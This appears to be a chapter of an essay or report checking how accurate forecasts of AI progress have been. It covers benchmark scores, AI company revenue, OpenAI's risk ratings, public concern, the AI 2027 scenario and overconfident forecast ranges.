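Better-worded survey questions would not make the experts' forecasts reliable. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet, and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The best available check on reliability is how accurate forecasts of nearer events have been.

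### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters at first badly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. The best score on the MATH benchmark was then about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, three years early. By Steinhardt's grading, the forecasts were also too low on a general-knowledge benchmark, but slightly too high on how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

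The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 with 80 experts on various subjects and 89 superforecasters. Domain experts gave a 21.4% probability to the result AI achieved on the MATH benchmark by mid-2025, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Both groups were further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

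In both cases, knowing about AI helped more than being good at forecasting. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but probably works badly when a field's progress has just sped up. However, the mathematics results are closely related, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several independent failures.

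Experts still disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics after the olympiad result. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI presented its proof for Navier–Stokes, one of those problems, the following year. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark scores that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

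The AI Digest survey gives a very different result. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI graded their predictions with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73% of the respondents reported some academic or professional experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
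|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. Epoch AI considers the forecasts good overall, with Cybench as the main exception.

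The table makes the errors look smaller than they were, because a percentage can't go above 100. Odds, meaning the number of tasks solved for each one failed, avoid this limit. On Cybench, forecasters expected odds of 1.6 and models reached 4.6, nearly three times as high. On OSWorld the result was 1.8 times the forecast, and on SWE-bench Verified the forecast was 1.7 times the result. By this measure, three of the four percentage forecasts were off by a factor of 1.7 or more, and two of those were too low.

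Some forecasters reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since good results would suggest a model could carry out attacks and might bring more scrutiny. But companies did report high scores, and the models did better than these forecasters expected. Others thought the problems looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this in its grading, citing estimates that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. A few weeks later, OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about one in six problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, below the median forecast. That isn't a strict ceiling, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, perhaps recalling some solutions from memory.

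Respondents who expected machines to surpass workers at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of results did little to show which group was right about 2030. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether a system with those scores can replace an employee.

### Forecasts of revenue, danger and public concern

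The same 421 people also forecast effects outside the laboratory. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the miss came from the starting figure the survey gave forecasters, $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The out-of-date figure therefore explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms, and faster growth than expected explains the rest. Revenue rose about 4.8 times in the year, while many respondents had assumed two to three times.

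These forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay. That is evidence against the idea that enthusiasts overestimate every practical effect of AI. Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. If companies are buying AI before they know how to profit from it, AI revenue could grow faster than AI's usefulness for a while. That would be consistent with McKinsey's flat figures on operating profit.

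Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| OpenAI's rating in 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

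A standard way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For the three resolved questions it is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the forecasters did no better than that here. Three questions are too few to establish much about their skill.

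Respondents' forecasts went most wrong on the biological question. Many doubted that a model could help invent a new threat, and they may have been right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated that possibility. Superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in an earlier study.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4%. Some who gave much higher forecasts thought job losses and safety worries would cause a sudden rise in concern.

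Forecasters sometimes predicted real-world outcomes more accurately than benchmarks. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 1.9 for revenue, 2.8 for the Cybench benchmark when measured in odds, and 3.2 for public concern. Accuracy depended partly on the quality of the data. Forecasters had a series of published scores for most benchmarks, but only an outdated figure for revenue and hardly any history of public concern about AI. Better records of how people use AI would probably improve forecasts of its effects more than another benchmark would.

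### Grading the detailed scenarios

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. It found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This was a self-assessment, though the result was mixed.

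At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from its publication to its superhuman coder would become 35, moving that stage from March 2027 to about March 2028. But progress did not stay at that pace. By November, the same forecasters had calculated from METR's inquiry that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who had cut the scenario's speed by a third because of the first grade would have been surprised by the second, although the two grades cover different things. The first combined many measures across the industry, while the second is about how much AI speeds up research at one company.

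It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's main claim in *Situational Awareness*, that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, but one of his smaller arguments can already be checked against revenue. He noted in 2024 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion that February, and asked what would happen if it kept doubling at that rate. The table extends the trend from the $2 billion figure.

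| Date | Six-month doubling from $2 billion | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $6.3 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $25 billion | Over $20 billion |
| September 2026 | $72 billion | Near $70 billion, from unnamed sources |

Aschenbrenner rounded the trend up to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, which was too high. The unadjusted trend was very accurate for two and a half years. It was also more accurate than the forecasts of the AI Digest respondents, most of whom seem to have assumed that growth would slow.

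This is some evidence for first-order forecasting, but it comes from one company's revenue, and few people would be repeating the calculation if it had been wrong. The trend must also end fairly soon, because doubling every six months until December 2030 would take OpenAI's revenue to more than $20 trillion a year, about two-thirds of the current US economy.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can express uncertainty by giving a range. If their 90% confidence ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten results should fall inside them. In the first year of forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned, two of the four results fell outside. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time.

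Carlini, whose agents built the compiler, ran a public quiz on his website that asked visitors for ranges on questions about the future of AI. He concluded in 2025 that most people were also overconfident, because the answers fell outside their ranges too often. Steinhardt had warned of the same overconfidence in his own ranges for GPT-2030, and AI probably reached GPT-2030's level in mathematics about four years early.

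Widening the ranges corrects overconfidence, while moving forecasts earlier corrects only pessimism. Wider ranges would have improved the forecasts for 2025 on Cybench, revenue, SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Moving those forecasts earlier, a tempting response to the failures on MATH, would have improved the first two and worsened the last two.

Even the most practiced forecasters revise their dates by large amounts, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did between April and November 2026. They had good reasons, including new evidence. But if seven months of news can move a central estimate that far, a plan for 2030 that depends on getting the year right is likely to fail.
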